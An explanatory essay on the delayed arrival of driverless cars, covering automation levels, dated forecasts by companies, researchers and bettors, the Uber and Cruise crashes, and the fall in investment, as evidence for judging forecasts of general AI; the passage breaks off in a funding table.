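# What the late arrival of driverless cars says about forecasts of general AI

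## Why do people who forecast general AI look at driverless cars?

A driverless car operates on public roads with no person in it ready to take over. Engineers have worked on such cars for decades, and in the mid-2010s many of them, along with carmakers and journalists, thought the work was nearly done. Their confidence rested on deep learning, the method that revived artificial intelligence (AI) after about 2012. The driverless car looked like it would be the method's first major product for ordinary people. But companies missed most of the dates they had announced, public driverless service began only in 2020, and it didn't reach ten US metropolitan areas until 2026. Meanwhile, deep learning produced good machine translation, chatbots and programs that write software.

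People who forecast general AI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, often called AGI) study the history of driverless cars partly because they have little else to check their judgment against. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND research report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning predictions whose outcome is now known. Driverless cars supply a good number of these, because named experts predicted when they would arrive and those dates have passed.

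Driving also looks like a smaller job than general AI. Most adults can learn it, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that a machine with the general abilities of a person "ought to be able to drive a car". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) goes further and calls self-driving "child's play" next to general AI, noting that trainers have taught apes, rats and even goldfish rudimentary driving. If the smaller job took much longer than the experts said, the larger one might too. That inference relies on several assumptions, including assumptions about what a driving system does and what it means for one to arrive.

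### Deep learning and the parts of a driving system

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. To train a network, programmers feed it examples, such as labeled photographs, measure how far its output is from the correct label, and adjust every weight slightly to shrink the error. After millions of such steps, the network can label new photographs without anyone having to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces such networks back to the 1970s and credits their rise around 2010 to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Deep learning's first clear successes included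 recognizing objects in images, which driving software badly needed to do. This is much of the reason people expected driverless cars so soon.

The typical driving system of the mid-2010s was a chain of separate parts, beginning with the sensors. Cameras picked up color, signs and traffic lights. Radar measured the distance and speed of objects, even in fog. Lidar, which times the echoes of laser pulses, gave a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings (Tesla didn't use it). Most systems also relied on a detailed map, which the company made by driving the same streets beforehand and recording lane edges, curbs, stop lines and traffic lights. Software matched live sensor readings to the map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite navigation could.

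Perception software turned the readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or something pale lying in the lane. Prediction software estimated where each road user would be over the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out, and a car with its turn signal on will probably turn. These predictions could be crude. Brooks remarked in 2019 that Tesla's system used only the positions and paths of other cars, not their brake lights or turn signals. Planning software then chose a path and a speed, and control software carried this out by steering, accelerating and braking.

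Engineers used deep learning in driverless cars mostly for perception, and still wrote much of the planning software as explicit rules. Each part depended on the output of the part before it. If the perception software classified an empty bag as a solid object, the planning software would stop the car, which was the correct response to its inputs.

### What counts as self-driving

The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by how person and machine divide the work. Up to Level 2, a person drives, with more or less help. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby, because it brings the car to a safe stop by itself when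 a component fails or the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed the system for.

Those conditions are the operational design domain: the places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which a system is meant to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 4 always comes with a domain. A typical Level 4 vehicle would be a taxi that carries customers within a fixed area of a city and, if something breaks, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over and calls for help. Level 5 has no limits of this kind. An owner could send a Level 5 car to an airport to collect relatives and bring them home, whatever the route and whatever the weather, so long as a person of ordinary skill could make the drive. (A whiteout snowstorm would excuse the car as it would excuse the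 person.)

Companies test driverless cars with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle, watches the system and takes over when needed. How often the driver steps in indicates how well the system works. Brooks cites a target at Uber of one intervention every 13 miles, which the company was far from meeting at the time. The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's automation level according to the role it designed the system to play, so a prototype can count as Level 4 even while a safety driver is still correcting it.

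Remote assistance is help from staff elsewhere when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognizes an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. The system does the driving in both cases. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, likewise limits the term to guidance and suggestions "without direct control of the vehicle". Steering and braking from elsewhere in real time is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. The distinction caused enough confusion that SAE International clarified the border between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support in its 2021 revision, according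 to its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

Two well-informed people can disagree about whether self-driving has arrived. By SAE International's definitions, Level 4 arrived decades ago with airport shuttles, which reached it comparatively easily because they run on simple, enclosed courses. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder task than a Level 4 shuttle behind barriers. So a level means little unless the manufacturer also states the domain, which may be narrow for business reasons as well as technical ones.

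In 2019, Brooks proposed a stricter test for driverless taxis. The vehicle must have no safety driver and must share ordinary streets with human drivers, and members of the public must choose the destination and pay. He added that riders should be able to go anywhere a present-day taxi would take them. Waymo's trial in Phoenix, then open to 400 pre-approved people, did not qualify.

| Vehicle | SAE level | Person aboard ready to take over? | Goes anywhere a taxi would? |
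| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airport shuttle on an enclosed course | 4 | No | No |
| Prototype taxi with a safety driver | 4, by design | Yes | No |
| Taxi without a safety driver, limited to part of a city | 4 | No | No |
| Car that can make any trip a person could drive | 5 | No | Yes |

The comments under Brooks's essay show the trouble this causes. Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, as saying that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". A reader answered with interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that the long estimate was for Level 5. The reader thought that taxis without safety drivers in a few fixed areas would already be a huge milestone. They were arguing about different events, so both of Urmson's forecasts could have been right.

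The 2016 edition of SAE International's driving automation standard avoids the phrase "driverless vehicle" because people had widely misused it for cars that need a human driver for part of the trip. The 2021 edition lists "self-driving" among its deprecated terms.

Forecasts of general AI are also hard to compare because they define the term differently. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a higher bar, "transformative AGI", which must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and already be in use on a large scale. They say that cars safer than human drivers would not meet this bar, even if they replaced every driving job. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. They note that a computer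 scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be correct. Anyone comparing driverless cars with general AI therefore has to compare the same stage of each, because a prototype of one is little evidence about the mass use of the other.

### Choosing the cases to learn from

Forecasters can study the case in hand, which for general AI means asking what current systems lack and how fast researchers are supplying it. They can also take the outside view, which means setting the details aside and asking how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. For example, a city planning a tram line might add up the time each stage should take. It might also look up how long other cities' tram lines took. The second figure is often longer because it includes delays that nobody thought to put in the plan.

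For general AI, it is hard to choose which class of past cases to compare it with. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible shortly before they happened, and others who announced hydrogen cars, drone delivery and cures for aging that did not come on time. A forecaster who starts from the first group will distrust skeptics, and one who starts from the second will distrust enthusiasts. Mitchell compares general AI with earlier predictions about AI itself. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and the mathematician Claude Shannon made a similar prediction the year after. Driverless cars fit well into this last class, but they also belong to a more recent one, the applications of deep learning, and most of the other applications did well.

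How far back the class should reach depends on what counts as a regime, meaning a period in which progress follows one method at a roughly stable pace. Failures from before a regime began are weak evidence about progress within it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses this idea in a formal model that treats the years of AI research so far as a series of trials, each of which could have produced general AI but did not. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next trial. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published the work, lists the start of the regime as one of the model's four inputs. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who counts from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth launched the field, has seventy years of failure to take into account, while one who counts from 2012 has fourteen.

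There are decent reasons to start the count with deep learning. Earlier methods each worked in a narrow field, and deep learning replaced them in one field after another. Its progress has also been unusually regular. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power behind the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that performance improves along a predictable curve as computing power and data increase. Investment is also much larger than in the 1980s boom, whose largest single project, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Four technology companies now spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

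Mitchell gives reasons to doubt the case for a new regime. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from rules that human specialists wrote down, were brittle, meaning they failed when a situation differed from what the rules covered. Mitchell sees the same problem in deep learning systems, which make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from their training data. In 2021 she expected the cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue. But the case for a new regime is mostly about how fast systems improve, and they can improve quickly while remaining brittle, as may be true in driving.

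### A stall is different from a winter

Enthusiasm for AI has collapsed before, in periods known as "AI winters", when progress slows across the field and funding and jobs decline. Mitchell describes one in the 1970s, after critical reviews in Britain and the United States, and another from the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The computer scientist Drew McDermott anticipated the second winter in 1984, when he imagined funding collapsing within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", with every startup failing and researchers hurrying to rename their projects.

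Thirty years later autonomous vehicles again failed to arrive on time, while the wider field kept advancing. This can be called a stalled sub-regime, in which one field of application falls far behind expectations while the regime around it continues. Sarma and colleagues think a real winter is still possible, through a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, for example. A winter would suggest that the method of the day has reached its limits, which affects everything people hoped to do with it, whereas a stall in one field leaves open whether the trouble lies in the method or the task. Driving happens at speed among people who can be killed, so mistakes do far more harm than a clumsy translation does. The stall is a warning about general AI if general AI will mostly face tasks like driving, but it may be largely specific to cars if those tasks are mostly like translation.

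Forecasters use driverless cars to consider three questions: how far to trust progress seen only in demonstrations, how long it takes to turn a system that usually works into a reliable one, and when general AI will arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the question of trust because they think early demonstrations repeatedly misled people about cars. Brooks, like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, also treats driving as evidence about when general AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues are warier of such comparisons because, they write, general AI would be unprecedented, which limits the value of any historical analogy.

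## What was predicted in the mid-2010s, and how did the forecasts turn out?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. They graded 27 as overoptimistic and had not yet graded the other four. Forecasters from the 1940s to the 1970s usually allowed fifteen or twenty years for their predictions to come true, while those on the list from 2016 allowed five at most.

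The list has some weaknesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compiled it as evidence of overoptimism, so it can't be used to estimate how many forecasters were more careful. Eight of the 31 entries come from Elon Musk of Tesla. The grades also depend on how one reads each prediction. Where a forecaster didn't say how widely available the cars would be, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders sometimes assumed that the prediction meant cars that were widespread or on sale. They note that without this assumption, test programs and pilot taxi services might make some of the entries true.

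### What the companies promised

At Google's headquarters on September 25, 2012, the governor of California signed a law on testing self-driving cars. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made two forecasts at the event. According to Mountain View Voice (2012), a local newspaper, he said you could "count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported for the Associated Press that Brin expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available within a decade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list only the first, five-year forecast, and grade it a miss. The ten-year forecast came true to a modest extent when Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. It was the first of its kind, according to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

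Three years after Brin's forecast, Chris Urmson, who still led the Google project, was asked when people could buy a driverless car. He said his goal was for his twelve-year-old son not to need a driver's license. Californians can get one at sixteen, so Fortune (2015) took this to mean four years. A goal is a weaker claim than a forecast, but Urmson was talking about a car for sale, which is much more ambitious than a taxi.

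Some carmakers promised more than others. Nissan (2013) said it would have several commercially viable cars with "Autonomous Drive" ready by 2020, at realistic prices. It named no automation level, and it described a prototype that could keep or change lanes and avoid collisions on highways. A generous reader could say that driver-assistance systems now do about as much. BMW Group (2016), with the chipmaker Intel and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, promised "highly and fully automated driving" in series production by 2021. Their shared platform was to cover Levels 3 to 5, so they could have kept part of the promise with a car that still needed a person on standby. The press release ends with a legal notice that its forward-looking statements are only predictions.

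Ford (2016) was more exact, stating that it intended to have a Level 4 vehicle, without a steering wheel or pedals, in high-volume commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. It expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that private buyers would have to wait longer.

John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in his September 2016 essay *Lyft Co-Founder* that autonomous fleets would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reports that he expected the cars to drive fixed routes as early as 2017 and changeable routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018, and to provide every Lyft ride within ten years. Zimmer also expected private car ownership to end in large cities by 2025.

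NVIDIA (2017), whose chips run much of the world's deep learning, announced with Audi that they would put "advanced AI cars" on the road starting in 2020. *Audi Is Using Nvidia Tech to Bring Self-Driving Cars to Market* (Korosec, 2017) described these as autonomous vehicles. According to NDTV (2017), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, specified Level 4 on stage, so the article does not appear to have exaggerated the companies' claim.

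Fortune (2016) reported in June that the Chinese search company Baidu wanted autonomous vehicles in ten cities in China within three years and mass production within five. By September, its target for mass production was 2020, according to a later article in Fortune (2016).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a self-driving prediction by Musk for every year from 2015 to 2023 except 2016. In 2015 he named 2017. In 2017 and 2018 he named 2019, and from then on he named either the current year or the next. Over eight years, his predicted date moved six years later. Judging by an April 2017 Electrek headline cited in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), his prediction that year was for a Level 5 car, "2 years away from sleeping in the car". Mitchell quotes his 2019 promise of "over a million cars with full self-driving" within a year. These robotaxis were to include private Teslas,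 which would earn fares while their owners weren't using them. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that this prospect persuaded many buyers to pay for the software in advance.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Date named | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brin (Google), September 2012 | People can experience driverless cars; commercial availability | 2017; 2022 | Driverless taxis in Phoenix from 2020 |
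| Nissan, August 2013 | Several affordable private cars, level not stated | 2020 | Missed, unless driver assistance counts |
| Urmson (Google), October 2015 | A private car that makes a driver's license unnecessary | 2019 | Missed; Waymo offers taxi rides |
| Baidu, June and September 2016 | Autonomous vehicles in ten Chinese cities; mass production | About 2019; 2020 | Missed; driverless taxis in more than ten cities by May 2025 |
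| BMW, July 2016 | Series production at Levels 3 to 5, for private cars and fleets | 2021 | Missed for driverless cars |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 robotaxi in high volume, no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; never entered service |
| Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed; Lyft left self-driving in 2021 |
| Nvidia and Audi, January 2017 | Level 4 Audi on the road | 2020 | Missed |
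| Musk (Tesla), April 2017 | Level 5 private car in which the owner can sleep | 2019 | Missed |
| Musk (Tesla), 2019 | More than a million cars with full self-driving | 2020 | Missed; about 30 taxis in 2025, with an employee aboard |

Companies postponed some of these dates and then missed the new ones. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) still gave 2022 as the start of Ford's rollout, which was to use software from the startup Argo AI, but Argo AI shut down before the end of that year. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025. Musk announced in October that it would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double, which would have meant about 60 vehicles.

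Brin's ten-year forecast is the only one in the table that can fairly be called correct, and only if a taxi service in one metropolitan area counts as commercial availability. Brooks applies a stricter standard, which excludes taxis that get help from remote staff. Of the twenty predictions by senior executives in his 2017 chart, eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and he counts none of them as fulfilled.

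### Did specialists believe it?

A chief executive who announces a date is also talking to investors, recruits and rivals, and has little reason to dwell on the chance of failure. So these announcements are weak evidence of what informed people expected, and many seem to have expected slower progress. In the article that reported Urmson's remark, Fortune noted that most auto executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said the company's first vehicles would be shuttles repeating a loop within a small area. He added that a Baidu vehicle might eventually drive like a person, but "not in two years", according to Gardner Business Media's *China's Baidu to Test Driverless Cars in U.S*.

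Machine learning researchers also predicted later dates than the companies did. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the researchers' median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at driving trucks by 2027. That was eleven years away, about twice as long as Ford or BMW allowed. The question was about technical feasibility rather than adoption, so they would presumably have predicted a later date for driverless trucks in everyday use.

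Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left the best record of what people in the field were willing to bet on. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability of ten cities by the deadline at 60%. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. He lost in July 2023, when Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified.

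Christiano was therefore the optimist in these conversations. Most people he asked, in technology firms and universities, thought even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. Three people are a small sample, and he was recalling the conversations seven years later. People who agreed with him would also have had no reason to bet against him. Still, his account fits Fortune's remark about auto executives, and ten cities in seven years was a milder claim than most of those in the table.

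Looking back in 2023, he thought that with the same evidence he should have said 30% to 40%. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology was by then mature enough for deployment and the exact date of the tenth city depended on a good many accidents, including a pandemic that had hurt ride-hailing. (He drew only a weak lesson for general AI, partly because few jobs punish a rare lapse as severely as driving does.)

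The strongest evidence on the other side is Waymo's 2018 agreements to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace cars for its taxi service. A company that expected to run a few hundred taxis for the next several years probably wouldn't have negotiated for 82,000. But these were maximums, so Waymo could secure a supply without having to take it. In May 2025 it had about 1,500 Jaguars on the road, according to Brooks's January 2026 scorecard. It had stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and was fitting out another 2,000 with a manufacturing partner. Those would bring the fleet to about 3,500, less than 5% of the original maximum.

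Large investments don't require much confidence either, as Christiano pointed out about the valuations of self-driving companies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that companies and investors spent about $100 billion on self-driving over a decade, in pursuit of a market worth more than a trillion dollars. On the simplest arithmetic, a 10% chance of winning a trillion dollars is worth $100 billion, so investors could have spent that much even if they thought failure was 90% likely. Some investors surely believed the announced dates, but the spending doesn't show that most of them did.

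### Scoring the skeptics

The people who doubted the companies also made dated forecasts, and these deserve the same treatment. Taxis that sometimes get remote assistance still count as driverless here. (Whether they should is a separate dispute.)

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a proof of concept. With this in mind, he put dates on a long list of events and promised to score himself every year until 2050. Most of his forecasts say "no earlier than" a given date. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, which favors cautious forecasters. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would so far be right about every event that has not yet happened. How close each date was is therefore more informative than whether it was technically right.

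Brooks predicted the spread of driverless taxi services well. He expected the first service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day, no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, so he was wrong by a few months if the suburbs count as a major city, and right if they don't. He expected services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and public driverless service reached ten metropolitan areas in 2026. He expected services in fifty of the hundred biggest cities no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) already counts this last forecast as correct, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove it wrong.

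Brooks did much worse at predicting what the taxis would be able to do. He predicted that a driverless taxi that picks up and drops off passengers at arbitrary places, even within a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't concede the point, because the cars get remote help from humans, and because they choose the pick-up spot themselves and rarely drop him right at his house.

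The complaint about drop-offs is the better of the two because it concerns the wording of Brooks's own prediction. A taxi that leaves you around the corner isn't quite what he described, but it is also far from the marked, bus-like stops he expected early services to use. Brooks accepts remote help when he scores the fifty-city prediction. He says he does this to make that prediction easier to beat, which is fair. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, one of his safest-looking dates would become his largest error about cars.

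His other wrong forecasts were too optimistic. He thought a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizable area by 2031 so that driverless cars could move freely, and he now says that no city except perhaps Singapore has considered this. He also expected dedicated freeway lanes for driverless cars, no earlier than 2021, and cars that exchange signals so that they can drive closer together, no earlier than 2024. Neither has appeared. Brooks describes his record across all his subjects as slightly too optimistic. On cars, he underestimated what engineers could get a taxi to do but expected cities to rebuild themselves around driverless cars more than they have.

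Allyn-Feuer reports that one of his own forecasts succeeded. In 2016 he predicted in print that Level 4 cars would not be commercialized, or close to it, by 2021, because of the long tail of situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. He was right in reply to the carmakers, but his prediction is hard to reconcile as a general statement with Waymo's Phoenix service, which by then was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

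In China, the more optimistic of two forecasts came closer. In March 2018, the country's information technology minister expected driverless cars in eight to ten years, while Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said three to five, according to *China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'* (2018). *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* reports that by May 2025, before the minister's range began in 2026, Baidu was already operating without drivers in more than ten cities and had provided over ten million rides. This was a taxi service rather than widespread private ownership, but the minister and Li had both predicted only that driverless cars would become a reality on China's roads.

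### Christiano's second forecast

When Christiano conceded his bets in July 2023, he made a new forecast. His median was about two and a half years, or around January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. For a harder version, in which the service had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, he said three and a half years. He had first posted two years for the easier version and two and a half for the harder one, but he lengthened both within a minute and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the figures were.

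Brooks's January 2026 scorecard makes it possible to check the forecast city by city, at almost exactly the median date.

| City | Among the fifty largest? | Open to the public at the start of 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | Yes | Yes, through Waymo's app |
| San Francisco | Yes | Yes, through Waymo's app |
| Los Angeles | Yes | Yes, through Waymo's app |
| Austin | Yes | Yes, Waymo cars through Uber |
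| Atlanta | Yes | Yes, Waymo cars through Uber |
| Las Vegas | Yes | In part: free rides with Zoox for approved applicants |
| Miami | Yes | No; Waymo planned to open in 2026 |
| Dallas | Yes | No; Waymo planned to open in 2026 |
| Houston | Yes | No; Waymo planned to open in 2026 |
| San Antonio | Yes | No; Waymo planned to open in 2026 |
| Orlando | No | No; Waymo planned to open in 2026 |

Five cities clearly qualified. In Austin and Atlanta, riders could ask Uber for a Waymo but might get a human driver instead, which seems too minor a defect to exclude those cities. Las Vegas, where Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox operated, was a doubtful sixth. Tesla's service in Austin doesn't count, because an employee sat in the front seat.

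At the median date, the count was half what Christiano had forecast. Waymo's plans for the year would bring it to ten cities, but Orlando is not one of the fifty largest by population within the city limits, so nine would count under his exact wording, or ten with Las Vegas. Orlando does qualify by metropolitan area, which is the more sensible way to count taxi service. Counted that way, public service reached ten areas in 2026, and Christiano's median was off by months. He had also said in 2023 that he would take his original bet again with a deadline of July 2028, and it looks like he would have won that bet comfortably.

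This forecast was much better than his 60% in 2016, but it was also easier to make. In 2016 nobody had a driverless service. By 2023 Waymo had one in Phoenix and was close to opening another in San Francisco, so he was predicting how fast a company could repeat something it had already done.

### How late the forecasts were

The errors were smallest for claims that driverless cars would carry ordinary people in at least one place. Brin's five years ended in 2017, three years before the Phoenix service opened. Urmson's date was a year too early, if a taxi ride counts as a substitute for owning a car. A claim like this comes true once the service works in one place, and the company can choose an easy one.

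Forecasts of service in many cities were further off. Christiano's forecast of service in ten US cities came true about three years after his deadline. Baidu wanted to operate in ten Chinese cities by about 2019 and had passed that number by May 2025, so it was up to six years late.

Ford, BMW, and Nvidia with Audi had forecast driverless vehicles for 2020 or 2021. At the start of 2026 these vehicles were about five years late and still hadn't arrived, so the total delay isn't yet known. Private cars that need no driver, which Musk and Urmson had both forecast for 2019, were even later. In 2025 the cars on sale to the public were still mostly at Levels 2 and 3, according to *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*.

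Forecasts of how much travel would be driverless were the furthest off, and the number of years they missed by understates the error. Zimmer had predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides by 2021, but Lyft gave up developing the technology that year. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had roughly 1,800 taxis in August 2025, while Musk had promised more than five hundred times as many for 2020.

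## How did the companies retreat, and did the rest of AI lose funding too?

By the end of 2024, most of the large American companies that had promised driverless cars had sold or closed the units developing them. The first serious setback came on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*, this was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, and it forced other companies to slow down.

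The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings the next year in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour with a safety driver at the wheel. Its system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 370 feet away, which is more than enough room to stop. But the NTSB found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," the investigators wrote, as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely. Uber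 had in any case designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment, supervision of drivers and safety culture, and faulted Arizona for lax oversight of testing. The crash was therefore evidence of a badly run test program as much as of problems with the technology. It also weakened the case for testing on public roads, which assumed that a person watching a fairly competent machine would catch its mistakes. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months.

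Waymo had planned to open a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. That December, it launched a service in Phoenix that Mind Matters (2020) describes as "very limited". The service still had safety drivers and took only customers from an earlier trial.

In April 2019, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in Detroit that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive. He kept the 2021 date but said the first vehicles would have narrow uses because the problem was so complex. Chris Urmson, who had once hoped that his son would never need a driver's license, was by then running the startup Aurora and had moved to the estimate of 30 to 50 years that Brooks quoted. If that estimate was only for Level 5 cars, he had changed his mind less than it seems.

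### Sales and closures

Uber and Lyft wanted driverless cars because drivers are a large part of the cost of a ride. But both companies were losing money in 2020, and the pandemic had cut demand for rides. That December, Uber handed its driverless unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to Urmson's Aurora. The deal was worth $4.0 billion, according to *State of Robotics* (2024), an industry review by the venture capital firm F-Prime. Investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in 2019. Uber took shares instead of cash and also invested $400 million in Aurora, so in effect it paid Aurora to take on the work.

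Lyft sold its self-driving unit, Level 5, to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in 2021 and expected to save about $100 million a year. Uber and Lyft still wanted to offer driverless rides, but they had decided that someone else should pay to develop the cars. Uber's later partnership with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta follows from that decision.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen jointly controlled, closed in October 2022 after failing to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and that Ford might not need to create the technology itself. Ford turned to driver-assistance features, which it could sell much sooner. Argo had started running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin only five months before it closed. Its technology was still improving, but its owners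 no longer expected it to pay for itself soon enough.

General Motors (GM) stayed in the business for longer. Its subsidiary Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco in September 2022 and hoped to have 5,000, according to The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now*. At the end of 2022, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that "we are entering the golden years of AV expansion" (WPR, *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year*, 2023).

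On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, as a Level 4 car is supposed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

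GM stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The competition was real, though GM had an interest in giving face-saving reasons. Competition would hardly have mattered if nobody could make a driverless taxi work. Brooks lists "the demise of Cruise" among the year's events, next to a big push by Waymo to expand.

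### How much investors withdrew

Investors began to withdraw well before Cruise's accident. Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, reported an analysis of 14 autonomous-technology companies that had recently gone public. Their market value had fallen by 81% on average since they listed. Velodyne, which made lidar sensors, had lost 95%, and Embark, which made software for self-driving trucks, had lost 97%. Waymo, Cruise and Argo were not listed companies, so the figure does not directly measure their value.

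Most newly listed companies were doing badly at the time. A fund that tracks the 80 largest recent US listings had fallen 63.5% from its February 2021 peak, according to Wolf Street's *As Autonomous-Driving SPACs Implode, Intel Slashes Mobileye IPO Valuation Target by 60%* (2022). An investor would have kept about 36 cents of each dollar invested in the fund and 19 cents of each dollar invested in the average driverless company. The real gap was probably wider, because the fund's loss is measured from its peak, while the companies' losses are measured from the day they listed.

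Yearly figures for private investment show the same pattern. The table sets F-Prime's count of venture funding for driverless-vehicle companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel beside worldwide private investment in AI, from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). (HAI is the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.)

| Year | Driverless-vehicle companies | All private AI investment |
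| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $8.2 billion | $58.2 billion |
| 2020 | $8.2 billion | $64.0 billion |
| 2021 | $9.7 billion | $132.4 billion |
| 2022 | $4.1 billion | $103.4 billion |
| 2023 | $2.2 billion | $96.0 billion |

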